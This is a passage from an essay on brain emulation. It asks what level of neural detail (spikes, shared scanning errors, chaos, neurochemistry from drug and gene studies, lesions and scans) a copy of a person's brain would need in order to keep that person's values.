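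Neurons can be highly sensitive without adding noise. Malyshev (2013) reports that neurons in slices of rat visual cortex responded to tiny inputs within about 2.5 milliseconds, partly by firing a spike earlier. These early spikes briefly raised the number of spikes, which then fell by the same amount, so the total stayed the same.

A more serious challenge to London and colleagues is that apparent noise may be a signal the experimenters haven't identified. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, trained mice to locate a pole with a single whisker and filmed the whisker at 1,000 frames a second. They measured variability by the Fano factor, the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its mean, which equals 1 for a process that fires at random at a steady average rate. Across whole trials the Fano factor averaged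 6.57. It was 0.73 when they counted spikes only in the 10 milliseconds around the peak response to a touch, and 0.54 when they also compared only similar touches. Some variation is unavoidable because neurons fire only whole spikes, and most of the neurons were close to the minimum this allows.

Most of the apparent noise in these neurons therefore came from differences in how the mice moved and touched the pole. Spikes from fifteen neurons would have been enough to detect 95% of the touches. But layer 4 is a favorable case because its main long-range input comes from the senses. In layer 5, which receives many other inputs, Hires and colleagues could relate only about a quarter of the spikes to touch. They suspect the layer 5 spikes would also look orderly if someone could record all the inputs, but they haven't shown this.

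Irregular firing is poor evidence of randomness. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a model whose output neurons follow fixed rules but produce spike trains that look random. Replacing these spikes with random ones at the same rate might destroy information.

*Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* (Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a few spikes can have wide effects. Ribeiro and colleagues used a laser to make single neurons fire in the visual cortex of awake, resting mice while imaging 100 to 300 neighboring neurons. Within about an eighth of a second, roughly 15% of the neighbors fired more than before, and fewer than 1% fired less. They had imaged only about a twentieth of the neurons nearby, and they estimate that more than 450 in all increased their firing.

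The response also carried information about where it began. In experiments with up to ten target neurons, a program that saw only the other neurons' activity identified the target about 60% of the time, compared with 10 to 25% for guessing. Its accuracy usually fell to chance only after many of the most informative neurons were removed. So a disturbance that London and colleagues would count as noise left a readable trace across much of the network. But the trace faded soon after the laser stopped. The response also grew slowly with the size of the disturbance, and seven spikes in the target produced less than twice the response that one did.

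Small disturbances can even affect behavior. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* cites an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which rodents detected the electrical stimulation of a single neuron, which fired a rapid train of spikes. But noticing a stimulus need not change what a person values. The researcher can feel a tap on the shoulder without caring any less about accuracy. A disturbance whose effects disappear in a fraction of a second can't have maintained her standards for twenty years, though it might change a close decision about one paper.

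These experiments therefore leave the noise argument plausible only for individual spikes and releases of neurotransmitter, which differ from one moment to the next while values persist. It doesn't apply to details that last, such as the strength of a synapse or the mixture of ion channels in a cell. The same synapse can have both kinds of detail. Whether it releases a packet of neurotransmitter at noon today probably doesn't matter to the researcher's values, but its probability of release, which noise does not scramble, may last for years.

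The third premise is also questionable. Values might depend on details that noise disturbs if other processes keep restoring those details, as a thermostat keeps a drafty room warm. The researcher's values would then be stable partly because of these processes, and a model that left them out could drift even though her brain does not.

### Random errors and shared errors

Brains may tolerate noise because much of it averages out. Suppose that a neuron responds to the average strength of 10,000 synapses, and that a copy gets each strength wrong by a typical error of 10%. If the errors are independent, some synapses are too strong, others are too weak, and the typical error in the average is only

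10% / √10,000 = 0.1%.

Now suppose that the copy makes every synapse exactly 1% too strong. Each synapse is ten times as accurate as before, but the error in the average is ten times as large, at 1%. Adding more synapses doesn't reduce this error, because a bias they all share doesn't cancel out.

Errors don't have to be identical to cause this problem. If N errors have a typical size σ and each pair has a small correlation ρ, the typical error in their average is about

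σ√(1/N + ρ).

With σ at 10%, N at 10,000 and ρ at only 0.01, this is again about 1%. A related objection to rate codes in *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* is that averaging over a population gives a reliable estimate only if the cells are independent.

Shared errors matter to anyone building a model of a brain because scanning and modeling tend to produce them. If an engineer infers the strength of synapses from their size and the conversion is slightly off, it will be off in the same direction for a whole class of synapses. A drug that acts on one type of receptor throughout the brain also causes a shared shift. The fact that people's values survive constant noise doesn't show that they would survive shared errors, because that noise is mostly independent. Values do survive some shared shifts, such as those from a slight fever or a missed meal, but human brains have long had to cope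 with those.

Even independent errors cancel out only when many synapses contribute about equally. If a decision depends on a few strong connections, averaging removes little of the error. Independent errors could also break a combination that works only as a whole, as in the simulated crab circuits.

### Whether the brain's scales can be separated at all

Milinkovic, who led the study of the five simulated regions, has also argued with Aru, in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), that computation in brains is "scale-inseparable." In a conventional computer, the program is cleanly separable from the hardware that runs it. In a brain, they argue, causal processes span ion channels, dendrites, circuits and whole-brain activity at once, so changing the implementation changes the computation. They also point out that brains combine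 continuous processes with discrete events such as spikes. In their view, brains have little energy to spare, and tight coupling between levels helps save it.

Their theory is about consciousness. They think a conscious machine might need this style of computation, though it wouldn't have to be made of living cells. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that they haven't fully established why these features should be part of what consciousness is and not just how biology produces it. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) relays a question from the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau: why would this be true of consciousness when it isn't true of other things the body does, such as controlling movement?

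Extending the claim to values would first require showing that a difference in fine detail can change what a person values while every coarser variable stays the same. Coupling between levels isn't enough to show this. In the closed version of the four-state example, the fine states determine what happens at every step, but the coarse description still works because all the states in a group have the same chance of moving to any given group. Examples of physical changes that alter the computation aren't enough either. Overheating can alter what any computer computes, but it may be a large enough change to appear in the coarse description.

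The second step would be to show that such a detail is part of the value and not just one of its causes. Critics say the argument about consciousness is missing the same step. Whether the detail is part of the value may depend on the theory of valuing, as with the algorithm behind a choice.

Milinkovic and Aru are probably right that a brain has no tidy boundary between program and hardware. A description that leaves out fine detail could still be a good approximation, and by Milinkovic's own measure, independence from fine detail is a matter of degree.

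### Chaos and long reflection

A copy could have the right values at the start and still diverge, because of the chaos that even a few connected neurons can show. A small initial difference d₀ grows at first roughly as

d(t) = d₀e^(λt),

where λ is positive. Greater accuracy then buys surprisingly little time. If the difference doubled every day, a copy that started a thousand times closer to the original would stay close for only about ten days longer. No practical improvement in scanning could keep the two in step for years.

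The copy could diverge from the researcher in detail and still share her values. Weather is chaotic, so nobody can forecast whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year, but we can still predict that a desert will have a dry climate. The researcher's passing thoughts may be similarly unpredictable while her values remain stable. The copy might think of different examples, read papers in a different order and phrase its reviews differently, and still refuse to publish on weak evidence.

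Long reflection is harder to assess. Suppose the researcher spends months deciding whether to publish a finding that could be misused. If the considerations that move her would all come up eventually, in whatever order, she will reach the same conclusion despite small differences along the way. But if talking early on to a worried security official rather than a hopeful patient changes which papers she reads, a small difference could decide her conclusion. Recordings of mouse cortex that cover fractions of a second can't show which case is more typical of people. It probably varies with the question, and small differences seem more likely to change her conclusion on a new question than on whether to falsify data.

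If her reflection can lead to different conclusions, there is no single answer to how she would rank outcomes after reflection. Her present brain gives each conclusion some probability, and V(b) must include these probabilities. Without them, even a complete molecular description of her present brain could not determine V(b) if later noise affected which conclusion she reached. Two brains would have the same reflective values if they had the same chance of reaching each conclusion, even if they reached different ones on a particular occasion.

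Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a copy should stay within the range of what the original might have done, and this standard allows this kind of divergence. It also suits trust that the copy inherits from the original. If the researcher might have reached widely different conclusions about some question, her colleagues were already trusting someone who could have reached any of them.

To deserve the same trust, the copy has to stay within her range and also make mistakes about as rarely as she does. Suppose that when she is tired, she approves a weak paper about once in a hundred reviews, and the copy does so once in ten. She might have made any one of the copy's mistakes, but the copy makes them ten times as often. A bias shared across its synapses could change that rate without making any single review look unlike hers.

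## What drugs and genes show about brain chemistry and values

A drug is a convenient way to produce a shared bias in a living brain. Citalopram, a common antidepressant, slows the removal of serotonin from synapses, and it acts on a great many synapses at once. If one dose can change what people care about, it is tempting to conclude that a copy of the researcher would have to reproduce her brain's molecules. The argument runs as follows:

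1. A small change in brain chemistry can change what a person values.
2. Two brains could therefore have the same wiring but different values, so a description that leaves out chemistry isn't sufficient.
3. Brain chemistry consists of molecules.
4. So a sufficient description must follow the molecules.

In *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, Siegel and Crockett (2013) accept something close to the starting point when they write of the "pharmacological manipulation of ethical values." The evidence for this starting point is fairly good, and much stronger than the support for the last step, though it is often unclear whether a drug has changed a value or something else.

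### The price of a shock

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, measured how much money people would give up to avoid causing pain. They gave 89 healthy volunteers either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo. Another 86 took either a placebo or 150 mg of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken a drug.

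The experimenters first adjusted the strength of an electric shock until each volunteer found it mildly painful. The volunteer then made 172 choices between a smaller sum of money with fewer shocks and a larger sum with more shocks. The volunteer always received the money, but in half the choices the shocks went to an anonymous stranger instead of the volunteer. At the end, a computer picked one of the choices and the experimenters carried it out.

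In the citalopram study, volunteers on placebo behaved as if a shock to a stranger cost them 44p and a shock to themselves cost 35p. For volunteers on citalopram, the amounts were about two thirds higher, at 73p and 60p. Over the session, they chose 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves than the placebo group did.

Levodopa had a weaker effect. It reduced the extra weight that people gave to a stranger's pain over their own, but it didn't significantly change either price. Volunteers on levodopa chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than those on placebo. Citalopram may also affect this extra weight, since a direct test didn't show a difference between the two drugs' effects on it.

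Crockett and colleagues summarized each person's choices by a harm-aversion parameter κ, which lies between 0 and 1. Their full model also allows for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Without that term, the model has the form that *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* uses, in which the value of switching to the more painful option is

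ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs,

where Δm is the extra money and Δs the number of extra shocks. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ close to 1 would give up a large sum to prevent one. A person is indifferent between the options when ΔV is zero, which means that (1 − κ)Δm = κΔs. The price of one shock is therefore

Δm/Δs = κ/(1 − κ).

Solving for κ gives κ = p/(1 + p), where p is the price in pounds. The values of κ below follow from the average prices.

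| Who receives the shock | Price on placebo | Price on citalopram | κ on placebo | κ on citalopram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 35p | 60p | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p | 0.31 | 0.42 |

The unit of money matters because κ measures how people weigh money against shocks. In pence, the prices for a stranger would give κ values of 0.978 and 0.986, which differ by less than 0.01. Crockett and colleagues report that citalopram raised κ for strangers by about 0.11 after they adjusted for changes in mood, so the unit was almost certainly pounds.

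Suppose someone offers a volunteer £6 to let a stranger receive ten more shocks. If the volunteer puts a price of 44p on each shock, the total is £4.40 and the volunteer accepts. If a drug raises that price to 73p, the total is £7.30 and the volunteer refuses. A drug can thus reverse a moral choice without making the person unrecognizable. For comparison, *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* describes two imaginary people, an antisocial one with a κ of 0.2 and a prosocial one with a κ of 0.8. The prosocial person's price per shock is sixteen times as high.

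### Whether citalopram changed a value

Crockett and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Neither drug changed how much shock people could tolerate. Volunteers had to press a key to get more money and more shocks in half the choices, and to get less of both in the other half. A drug that only made them slower to act would have reduced the shocks in one half and increased them in the other. People on citalopram reported feeling somewhat more "feeble" and "troubled," but these differences could have been due to chance, and adjusting for them did not remove the drug's effect.

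Citalopram raised the price volunteers put on their own pain by about the same proportion as the price they put on other people's, so the higher price doesn't necessarily mean that they cared more about others. Crockett and colleagues suggest that the drug affects how the brain weighs bad outcomes against good ones in general. Levodopa may have changed the volunteers' judgment rather than their values. One of the researchers' explanations is that people are cautious because they are unsure how badly a stranger will suffer, and that levodopa reduces this uncertainty. Watson would want to know which price a volunteer would defend in a cool moment the next day, but the experiment didn't test this.

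Some earlier experiments that Siegel and Crockett review had similar results. In one, people on citalopram were less willing to approve of harming one person to save several than people on a placebo or on atomoxetine, a drug that acts on noradrenaline. Nearly all of this effect came from people who scored high on a test of empathy. In bargaining experiments, citalopram made people less likely to reject unfair offers, and lowering their serotonin made them more likely to. These studies support the general idea, but Crockett worked on them too, and they used different tasks, so they don't replicate the change in the price of a shock.

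Other results fit less well. *Tryptophan-enriched diet or 5-hydroxytryptophan supplementation given in a randomized controlled trial* tested a substance the body turns into serotonin. People who took it judged a character more harshly in stories where bad behavior led to a good ending, but their ratings of three other kinds of story didn't change. In *Direct serotonin release in humans shapes aversive learning and inhibition*, a drug that releases serotonin seemed to make people less sensitive to losses, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more serotonin makes bad outcomes matter more.

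Citalopram may not have raised serotonin in the relevant brain regions. According to *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions*, a single dose of this type of drug can lower serotonin in some of the regions that serotonin neurons supply. The rise from 44p to 73p comes from one experiment with 43 people on the drug, so its size is uncertain. It is much more certain that a common drug can shift moral choices somewhat.

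### Gambling and shopping on dopamine agonists

Parkinson's disease damages the brain's dopamine system, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. These impulse-control disorders last much longer than the effects of one dose of citalopram and can ruin a person's finances or marriage.

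Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, studied 470 Parkinson's patients in Luxembourg. Of the 253 who took dopamine agonists, 15.4% showed signs of an impulse control disorder, compared with 6.9% of the 217 who didn't. The rate among 429 people without Parkinson's was 4.6%, which was not significantly different from the rate among patients who took no agonists, so the disease alone probably doesn't explain the higher rate among those who took them.

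The study did not randomly assign patients to treatments. Those on agonists had developed Parkinson's about three years younger and had been ill for longer. When Binck and colleagues made the groups comparable in age at diagnosis, the rates were 14.9% and 7.4%. Among patients over 65, they were 12.5% and 4.3%. Doctors may still have chosen agonists for patients who differed in ways the study didn't measure.

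Changes in patients over time make it more likely that agonists cause impulse control disorders. Binck and colleagues followed 102 patients who stayed on agonists for two years, and the share with a disorder rose from 7.9% to 26.5%. It stayed at 5.6% among 54 patients who never took them during that time. In a French study described in *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders* (Corvol, 2019), about half of the patients who had ever taken an agonist developed a disorder within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who had not. The risk was higher with higher doses and with longer treatment.

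The disorders also gradually disappeared when Corvol's patients stopped taking agonists. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, similarly found most of these behaviors less common in people who had stopped than in those still taking the drugs. Stopping is difficult because it can worsen movement and cause withdrawal symptoms. In *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, 53.8% of affected patients still had a disorder after an average of 4.4 years, but withdrawing the agonist was considered for only 19.2% of them. That result is therefore weak evidence about whether the disorders outlast the drug.

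Some patients also recover without any obvious change in treatment. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, followed 30 affected patients for two years, and 18 recovered. Medication changes did not differ noticeably between those who recovered and those who didn't, though a study this small could easily miss a difference.

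Whether these patients' values changed depends on the theory of valuing. The World Health Organization's definition, which Binck and colleagues quote, describes impulses "the person experiences as uncontrollable." A patient who gambles away his savings and is horrified by it resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. By Watson's standard, he has a new craving but his values haven't changed. On Schroeder's theory, he may well have a new desire, because the drug acts on the system that carries the reward signal. A patient who came to believe that gambling was the best use of his money would be a clearer case of a changed value, but counts of gambling and shopping don't distinguish the two kinds of patient.

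These results also show that "the level of dopamine" is too crude a variable. Corvol found no strong association between levodopa and the disorders, even though levodopa raises dopamine. Binck and colleagues point out that agonists, unlike levodopa, favor a type of dopamine receptor called D3, which has a role in emotion and thought. A model with a single number for dopamine would treat the drugs as interchangeable and fail to predict the gambling associated with agonists.

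### A worm that feeds alone

The best case for including chemistry comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*. Its 302 neurons have largely the same connections in every individual, according to *Social creatures*. Yet worms of the common laboratory strain feed alone, while most wild strains gather in clumps where food is plentiful.

Much of this difference comes from one gene, *npr-1*, which encodes a receptor on neurons. The two versions of the receptor differ in just one of the amino acids that make up the protein. *A Modular Library of Small Molecule Signals Regulates Social Behaviors* reports that the solitary worms have a highly active version and the clumping worms a less active one. Solitary worms also clump when researchers disable the gene. According to *Neuropeptide GPCRs in C. elegans*, the receptor seems to affect feeding mainly through one type of neuron, called RMG.

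Someone with only a wiring diagram would therefore have trouble telling a solitary worm from a clumping one. Adding one number for how active the receptor is would probably be enough. Changing one amino acid and disabling the whole gene are very different molecular changes, but both reduce the receptor's activity and make worms gather.

This number describes what the receptor does, and its effect on behavior depends on the rest of the worm and its surroundings, so it would be a mistake to call it the worm's sociability. *Regulation of hyperoxia-induced social behaviour in Pristionchus pacificus nematodes* mentions the suggestion that worms clump to escape high oxygen levels rather than for company. Andersen, Bloom and colleagues (2014), in *A Variant in the Neuropeptide Receptor npr-1*, found that the same gene also affects body size, the number of offspring and resistance to infection.

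### Voles without an oxytocin receptor

Prairie voles are small rodents that form lasting pairs. For decades, experiments suggested that the hormone oxytocin was essential to this bonding. Drugs that block its receptor prevent adult voles from bonding, and extra oxytocin makes them bond sooner.

Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to breed three lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. They housed each vole with a normal partner of the opposite sex for a week, then let it choose between the partner and a stranger. Voles from all three lines huddled with their partners, as normal voles do. They attacked strangers too, although males from one line didn't clearly do so. The voles cared for their young, but the mothers raised fewer and lighter pups, probably because they released less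 milk.

The drugs in the earlier experiments may have affected something besides the oxytocin receptor. Or voles that never had the receptor may have developed another way to bond. Berendzen and colleagues looked for higher levels of oxytocin or the related hormone vasopressin and found none, but they couldn't rule out subtler compensation. Berendzen and Manoli (2022), in *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, describe a clear case of compensation in zebrafish. Reducing the activity of certain genes causes severe defects in blood vessels, but fish that lack one of these genes from the start look normal because other genes become more active.

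If compensation explains why the mutant voles still bond, bonding is multiply realizable to some extent. But this is weaker support than it might seem for leaving the receptor out of a copy of an adult brain. The mutant voles grew up without the receptor, whereas the researcher's circuits developed with hers. Omitting it from her copy would be like giving the drug to an adult vole, because the copy's circuits would have had no chance to compensate during development.

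The mutant voles also differed from normal voles in some respects. In a later study, which Sanders describes in a report from UC Berkeley, Annaliese Beery, Alexis Black and colleagues tested the same voles for friendship. Normal voles prefer a familiar companion to a stranger after about a day together, but the mutants took up to a week. In a group of voles with many connected rooms, normal voles stayed near their companions at first, while the mutants mixed as if they had no companion there. Female mutants pressed a lever more to reach their mates than to reach strangers, but no more for friends than for strangers. As with the crab circuits, whether the two kinds of vole behave alike depends on the test conditions.

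### What sensitivity to molecules implies

Evidence that brain chemistry affects a person's values does not show that those values must be described molecule by molecule. A model of a brain may need a variable for the combined effect of some molecules without having to track each one, just as a recipe gives the amount of salt without giving the position of each grain.

Let w be the brain's wiring, m its complete molecular state and e(m) a summary of that state, such as how active each type of receptor is in each region. Suppose that a person's values depend on the molecules only through this summary:

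V = h(w, e(m)).

A drug changes the brain's molecules (m), which changes e(m) and can in turn change a person's values (V). Values are therefore sensitive to molecules, but w and e(m) together are still enough to determine them. An ordinary drug experiment can't show otherwise, because that would require two brains with the same w and e(m) but different values, and the drug is meant to change e(m).

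In the citalopram experiment, the experimenters controlled only the total amount of the drug. A 30 mg dose contains more than 50 billion billion molecules, and they did not need to know where any particular one went to find a shift in the average price. The effect also seemed to grow with the dose per kilogram of body weight, though Crockett and colleagues warn that body weight may be related to serotonin in other ways.

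However, an average across 43 people is easier to match than one person's values. The same dose of citalopram affected people with high and low empathy scores very differently, so the dose alone would not predict its effect on the researcher. A builder would need to know how her brain responds, which could require a separate number for each type of receptor in each region, or even in each cell.

Sandberg and Bostrom's list puts states of neuromodulation at level 5 and neurotransmitter concentrations at level 6. The drug and worm results are good evidence that a wiring diagram alone is too coarse, and they may mean that a sufficient description must include the detail at one of these levels. Level 6 is molecular in the sense that it includes amounts of particular substances. But it is much less detailed than level 10, which includes the position of every molecule, and nothing in these experiments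 requires that much detail.

### Chemistry that changes what a brain learns

A defender of the molecular view can reply that brain chemistry controls what the brain learns as well as adjusting a person's current choices. A summary of the chemistry that is detailed enough to explain those choices may be too coarse to explain learning. If Schroeder is right about desire, the chemical control of learning directly affects what a person wants.

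Consider a simple rule by which a synapse changes its strength S:

change in S = α × a × d.

Here α is the learning rate, a is 1 if the synapse has just been active and 0 if it hasn't, and d is how far dopamine is above or below its usual level. Suppose dopamine is one unit above its usual level at one moment and one unit below at another. If the synapse is active only at the high moment, it gets stronger by α. If it is active only at the low moment, it gets weaker by α. The synapse changes in opposite directions even though average dopamine and average activity are the same in both cases.

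For example, a burst of dopamine when the researcher catches an error could strengthen her habit of checking, while the same burst when she finishes early could teach her to hurry. A copy with the right average level of dopamine but the wrong timing might in its first week review papers just as she does, but a year later be much more careless.

The Parkinson's patients may be an example of this in people. Their disorders became more common over two years of treatment, and Corvol's patients recovered only gradually after stopping. If only the current amount of the drug mattered, the behavior should appear and disappear about as fast as the drug does. The delay suggests that the drug has lasting effects, such as learned habits or a change in how strongly cells respond to dopamine. Rising doses could also explain the increase, and Binck and colleagues had no record of doses before their study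 began. But rising doses wouldn't explain the slow recovery.

Reproducing how a brain learns may not require modeling every molecule. A builder could replace the average level of dopamine with a signal that varies from moment to moment and from place to place, and give each synapse a few extra variables for its recent activity. That might be enough, unless the chemistry inside a synapse determines which changes last in a way that no small set of numbers could summarize. Experiments that give someone a drug and measure choices a few hours later can't settle this, because they end before most of the learning has happened. A better test would track what people or animals come to want over months and compare it with the predictions of models that include different amounts of the chemistry. Without such a test, a builder could match all of the researcher's present preferences and still get the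 update rules slightly wrong. The same error would then affect everything the copy learned, so its values could drift steadily away from hers.

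## What lesions, scans and wiring diagrams show

A drug reaches synapses all over the brain, so drug experiments reveal little about which structures a person's values depend on. Injuries, scans and wiring diagrams reveal more, at scales from whole regions to single connections. At each scale, the test is whether a description could distinguish the researcher from an equally able colleague with different values.

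### Damage to one region

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low behind the forehead, near the midline. People who lose it as adults usually keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules, but they feel much less compassion, shame and guilt. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 imaginary scenarios to six patients with damage to this region on both sides of the brain and compared their answers with those of 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

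The groups gave similar answers to 11 "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and toward one. They differed on 21 "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The six patients' odds of saying yes to these were 2.8 times those of healthy people and 3.3 times those of the other patients.

The difference came from 13 dilemmas on which ordinary people disagree, such as whether to smother one's baby to save a group of people. On these, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If a healthy person would say yes one time in five, a patient would say yes slightly more than half the time. On the other eight personal dilemmas, nearly everyone gave the same answer, and so did the patients. For example, none of the patients would abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for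 it.

Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favor of saving lives, and relied on these rules because they lacked the usual emotional reaction. The study had only six patients, but *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine other studies in which patients with frontal injuries or dementia showed the same shift.

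It is less clear that the damage makes people more utilitarian in general. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with this damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people, which leaves both players worse off. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that a simple change in emotional responsiveness can't explain both results. It also points out that the games involved real money, while the dilemmas had no consequences. Koenigs and colleagues had proposed that the damage blunts concern for others and makes people less able to control their anger when provoked. This is plausible, but it would mean the injury alters several things at once.

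Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may impair judgment. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, patients with this damage judge actions mainly by their outcomes and tend to neglect the person's intentions. They may care about harm as much as before and yet misjudge an attempted harm that failed.

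Damage to the hippocampus can push moral judgments the other way. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to both hippocampi approved of sacrificing one person to save several less often than healthy people did. The simplest interpretation is that several regions produce such judgments together, and that neither region contains a person's opposition to killing.

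The effects of prefrontal damage also depend on the person's age when it occurs. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behavior that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. The region may therefore help people acquire values as well as apply them.

None of this makes a description of regions sufficient, since the researcher and a careless colleague both have an intact ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

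### Losing half the brain

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, usually in children. The operation weakens one side of the body, especially the hand, and takes away half the field of vision. Yet many of the children walk, talk and go to school afterward, and parents and doctors often find their personalities much the same.

A person can lose half the brain with less apparent change in character than a small prefrontal injury can cause. One explanation is that the hemispheres partly duplicate each other, whereas Koenigs's patients had lost the same region on both sides. Disease had also often damaged the lost hemisphere for years beforehand, giving the healthy one time to take over, and young brains reorganize more easily than adult ones. Impressions of a child's personality are in any case a weak test of values, which are still forming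 at that age.

Even if the children's values did survive intact, this would not support using a coarse description, because the remaining hemisphere still has all its synapses and molecules. Similarly, a library with two copies of every book can lose one copy of each without losing any text, but this doesn't mean that summaries could replace the books.

### What brain scans can predict

Magnetic resonance imaging lets neuroscientists compare healthy people region by region, for example by measuring how thick the cortex is or how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used data from about 50,000 people to test how well such measurements track differences between individuals.

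Their main analysis covered 3,928 children aged nine and ten and 41 measures of their abilities, mental health and background. The median correlation between a brain measurement and one of these measures was 0.01, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The largest correlation that held up in a second group of children was 0.16. If the scores follow bell curves, someone who used that measurement to guess which of two children had the higher score would be right about 55% of the time. Combining many brain measurements raised the best correlation to 0.39, which would make the guess right about 63% of the time.

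Earlier studies often reported stronger links, but many were too small to be reliable. In a typical sample of 25 people, chance alone can shift a correlation by as much as 0.5 in either direction. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that methods combining many measurements don't always need thousands of people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, looked for better ways to design such studies. Both papers address detecting links reliably, but a reliable link can still be far too weak to identify one person's values.

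It would be a mistake to infer from these weak correlations that differences between regions don't matter. Suppose that a trait is the sum of N independent features of the brain that all vary equally and count equally. The correlation of each feature with the trait is then

r = 1/√N.

If a trait is the sum of 100 independent brain features that contribute equally, each feature's correlation with the trait is only 0.1, even though together they determine it completely. With 10,000 features, each correlation is 0.01, the same as the median that Marek and colleagues found. Features can also matter only in combination. If a trait appears whenever two regions are both active or both quiet, the activity of either region alone may not correlate with the trait at all.

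Measurement error hides some of the relation as well. When researchers scanned the same child twice, the two measurements of how regions' activity moved together had a correlation of only 0.48. The tests of cognitive ability were much more consistent, at 0.90. The standard correction for such errors turns a correlation of 0.16 into

0.16 / √(0.48 × 0.90) ≈ 0.24,

so better scans of the same kind would help only a little. The larger limitation may be that each cortical region in the analysis contains tens of millions of neurons, and the scan averages over all of them.

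Correlations across people also can't reveal the importance of something everyone has. Nearly every child in the study had a working ventromedial prefrontal cortex, just as they all had sodium channels. Marek and colleagues note that effects are often much larger in studies of lesions or of changes within one person. A builder therefore couldn't learn what the researcher values from current scans, but those scans don't show how fine-grained a sufficient description would have to be.

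### When the brain's activity stops

Some scans record the brain's activity and others record its structure, and a builder needs to know whether a person's values could survive in structure alone. Some operations on the heart and large arteries provide a natural test because they use deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, in which surgeons cool the patient and stop the flow of blood. The cortex can fall electrically silent, yet patients can still recall long-term memories afterward. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, cite this as evidence that memories don't depend on continuous activity.

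The same reasoning probably applies to values. If the researcher's concern for accuracy existed only as ongoing brain activity, stopping that activity would erase it permanently. People who recover well from this operation don't seem to wake up with no values or someone else's, although this is an everyday observation, not a careful comparison. Some patients do suffer brain injuries during such operations, but a lack of oxygen can damage the brain's structure as well as stop its activity.

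This means that something other than ongoing activity stores values, but it doesn't mean that an inactive brain is valuing anything. If valuing is a disposition, the researcher may keep her values while her cortex is silent, as she does in dreamless sleep. If valuing requires current feelings, she would keep only what she needs to value things again. In either case, a builder could start from a static record but would still need a model of how the neurons behave once activity resumes.

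The operation also doesn't show which structures do the storing. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe an experiment on dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron where many synapses form. Spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappeared when the tissue cooled and reappeared in the same places when it warmed. Something else in or around the cells must have preserved their locations. An image taken while the tissue was cold would not have shown the spines, even though the tissue could still restore them.

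### What neuroscientists think stores memories

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024 about the physical basis of long-term memory. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that it consists mainly of lasting changes in neural connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details. They disagreed about what someone would have to measure to read a memory from a preserved brain. A majority thought that reading at least some memories would require knowing the types and locations of individual biomolecules. The two views are compatible, because a synapse's receptors may be useful only for estimating its strength.

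The respondents were also divided about whether someone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from a preserved brain. The median probability they gave was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. They also estimated the probability that someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduces an animal's memory-based behavior. The median was 40% if the builder had only a structural map of the animal's brain and recordings from other members of its species, and 62% if the builder also had recordings from the same animal's cells.

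These responses are evidence of what the field believes, and only 7 to 12% of the people invited took part. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) concluded that most studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence was still missing.

Memory is also not the same as values. The survey's examples of memories were a route through a maze and a password, and it didn't separate memories of events from learned skills. Koenigs's patients usually had good memories and knew the rules of moral behavior, but they gave unusual answers to some dilemmas. The researcher might forget the retraction that first made her careful and still be just as careful. If people learn their values, brains may well store them in much the same way as memories, but a builder who recovered the researcher's memories would still have to show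 that the copy weighed reasons as she does.

### How much of the wiring is known

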